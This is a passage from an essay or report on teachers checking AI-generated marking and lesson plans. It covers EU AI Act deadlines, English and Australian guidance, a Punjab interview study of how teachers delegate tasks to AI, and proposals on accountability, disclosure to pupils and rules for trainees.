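None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for education and the other areas in Annex III. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

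If a vendor first sells a marking tool before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date, and new customers can keep buying the unchanged version. Vendors often replace the AI model inside a product, which may or may not count as a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private school could therefore use an unchanged older tool indefinitely, while a state school would have until 2030 if it counts as a public authority.

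One duty already applies, and it covers lesson planning as well as marking. Since February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy. At first they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that it was sufficient. Under the July regulation, they need only take measures that support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any individual's level. A school could probably comply by offering a decent short course, even if teachers were no better at finding errors afterwards.

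### Guidance in England and Australia

England's guidance covers lesson plans, which the EU's high-risk rules leave out. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023, updated August 2025) sets out the government's position for schools and colleges. Because AI can be unreliable, the department wants staff to use professional judgement to check any AI-generated content for "appropriateness and accuracy". According to The Independent, the guidance suggests that AI could help with letters, reports and lesson planning.

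The department also argues that people can only sense-check AI's results if they have "a schema against which to compare them". A teacher has to know roughly what a good answer looks like before she can recognise a bad one, so the rule is hardest to follow for the teachers who most need it.

One of the free training modules from England's Department for Education, open to all school and college staff, covers how to use an AI tool and why staff should check its output. School leaders' unions welcomed the materials but said schools needed more investment to benefit from the technology.

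Australia's education ministers published the Australian Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* in October 2023, and schools began using it in the first term of 2024. It is meant for everyone connected with schools, including teachers, pupils, parents and companies. The ministers agreed to review it every year, but they endorsed the department's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* only in June 2025, so even an annual review can be well behind the software.

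The Independent Education Union, which represents staff in Australia's non-government schools, liked the framework's recognition of teachers' subject expertise. But in *Gaps remain in the AI framework for schools*, it complained that the framework neglected continuing consultation with the profession, the commercial reach of AI companies, and workload assessments. Workload assessments matter most for over-reliance, because they could measure how long checking AI output takes before anyone tells teachers to do it.

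Many teachers have no such document to follow. Among American teachers, as an earlier survey showed, only 18% report formal guidance from administrators.

### What teachers in Punjab check against

*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* suggests that teachers hand work over to AI when they have something to check it against. Between March and October 2026, the researchers interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in government, private, charity and vocational institutions in Punjab. They coded how much of each task the teachers would give to AI. The table shows six of the twelve tasks.

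| Task | Would accept an AI draft or more | Ideas, formatting or checking only | No AI | Unclear | What teachers check the output against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | The syllabus |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | The textbook |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | A rubric or answer key |
| Feedback to pupils | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | A rubric and their own reading of the work |
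| Learning objectives | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | Their own goals for the class |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | What they know about the pupil |

In what the researchers call "standard-anchored delegation", a teacher hands over part of a task when a standard outside the AI, such as a textbook or a marking rubric, defines a correct result and she can apply that standard. For example, a computer science teacher asked AI for a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests but treated checking them against the textbook as necessary. A private-school teacher accepted AI marking of multiple-choice questions, but accepted it for other work only if the AI had the full rubric.

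This is sensible, but checking against a standard reveals only the faults that the standard covers. Comparing a question with the textbook shows whether it is on the syllabus. The car question from the Munich trial, which gave no time or distance, would probably pass that check against any chapter on acceleration.

Textbooks can also be wrong. One college restricted teachers' use of ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook, and the researchers don't report which was right. This may not matter much to a teacher in Punjab, because her pupils will sit an exam based on the book. The researchers expect teachers to behave differently where the curriculum gives them more freedom. Fewer parts of the job would then have a written standard, and teachers might hand over less work to AI.

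A standard also doesn't help a teacher who doesn't understand it. One science teacher with 17 years' experience had to teach an unfamiliar topic, differentiation, to a class preparing for an international exam. The teacher tried twice with AI's help and failed, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook before using AI.

Four of the five private-school teachers would accept AI drafts of quiz marks, but only one of the six government-school teachers would, even though their quizzes had answer keys. Several of the government-school teachers said that pupils expect to see their teacher's own effort. That may fully explain the difference, but most of the private-school teachers also had strong support from their schools, and none of the government-school teachers did. Teachers with good tools and classes of 25 may find AI marking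 easier to try.

The researchers coded what teachers said they did or would do, and didn't observe them working. One researcher did all the coding, and a sample of thirteen teachers is too small to show how common these practices are. The study is most useful for explaining why the same teacher will take a lesson's activities from ChatGPT but keep their own objectives.

### A ban and a missing rule

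At the college that restricted ChatGPT, teachers kept using it informally after the vice-principal prohibited it, and administrators used it for their own work. A ban like this may make checking worse, since a teacher who isn't supposed to be using ChatGPT can't easily ask a colleague to look over what it wrote.

The lack of a rule can hold careful teachers back from using AI. One rural government teacher was waiting for instructions from the department before using it more widely. In the charity school, teachers used AI for ideas and then submitted their work to a coordinator, who could recognise AI-written plans. Elsewhere, checking was mostly left to individual teachers.

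These are single cases from interviews, and a stronger test wouldn't be hard to run. An education department could introduce a checking rule in half of its schools a term before the others, and collect teachers' AI drafts along with the versions that reached pupils. If teachers under the rule corrected more of the errors in the drafts, that would be much better evidence that the rule had an effect than teachers saying they follow it.

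### The case for making the teacher answerable

Somebody has to be responsible for a mark or a worksheet, and the teacher is the obvious choice because she knows the pupils, decides whether to use the AI output, and is usually the last person to see it before they do. A parent who questions a grade needs a person who can explain it. A teacher who expects to answer for mistakes also has more reason to look for them than she would if the vendor took the blame.

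One objection to these rules is that checking is a formality when teachers lack the time or skill to do it. A mathematics teacher in a Punjab government school, with classes of 50 to 70 pupils, described losing a month of lessons to polio campaigns, elections and exam supervision. The teacher said of those returning to such a backlog, "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." A teacher with five classes of 60 who spends two minutes checking each AI-marked quiz needs ten hours for one round of quizzes. Spending ten seconds on each takes 50 minutes, and the teacher can still truthfully claim to have looked at every quiz.

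Putting all the responsibility on the teacher may make the output worse. If the vendor and the school can point to her approval whenever something goes wrong, the vendor has less reason to improve the software and the school has less reason to give her time to check its output.

Each argument is right about a different kind of error. A teacher should answer for a wrong date in her own subject if she had reasonable time to check, because her job requires the knowledge to catch it. She can't fairly answer for behaviour plans that change with the pupil's name, since that fault doesn't show in any single plan. The AI Act will require schools to keep logs, which could help them find such faults by comparing AI marks across groups of pupils.

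Schools can also narrow what each teacher has to check. The Punjab researchers recommend letting teachers check test papers against the textbook while a coordinator or head of subject reviews the term's learning objectives. They also want schools to count checking as part of teachers' workload. This would cost money, but it would show whether AI saves any time after proper checking.

### Telling pupils what the teacher checked

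The AI Act will require schools to tell pupils when high-risk AI helps to decide their grades. The student in the Punjab study cared instead about whether the teacher had used judgment. This student accepted feedback worded by AI if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading.

The teachers disagreed about whether to disclose their use of AI to students. One would always do so. Another expected students to dismiss the feedback as "all generative AI response", but was happy to disclose AI marking based on a rubric.

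The researchers suggest a notice that describes the teacher's review, for example by naming the rubric she marked against and the questions whose comments she rewrote. This gives a pupil more information than a label saying that the school uses AI. It might also make the teacher check more carefully, because otherwise she would have to invent the details. The researchers also propose software that drafts the notice for her to confirm, which would weaken this effect unless the software recorded only changes she had really made.

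### Rules for trainees

Teacher-training programmes need different rules, because trainees have to learn to plan as well as produce good plans. Pearce (2026), in *From tools to thinking partners*, argues that teacher education providers face the question of how to include generative AI while preserving trainees' thinking about teaching and enabling them to evaluate the AI's output critically.

A workable rule would require trainees to hand in the AI draft with the finished plan, as the Munich researchers did with physics tasks. A supervisor could then discuss with the trainee what she changed and why she kept the rest. If trainees weren't punished for using AI, the rule would also give them less reason to reword a draft just to hide its source, as some in Algeria may have done.

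Requiring trainees to submit the AI draft with their edited plan would also have drawbacks. Supervisors would have to read two documents instead of one, and a trainee could ask ChatGPT for a deliberately poor draft to make her corrections look impressive. Programmes would still need to see some planning done without AI, because comparing the two versions shows how well a trainee edits but little about whether she could have written the plan herself.
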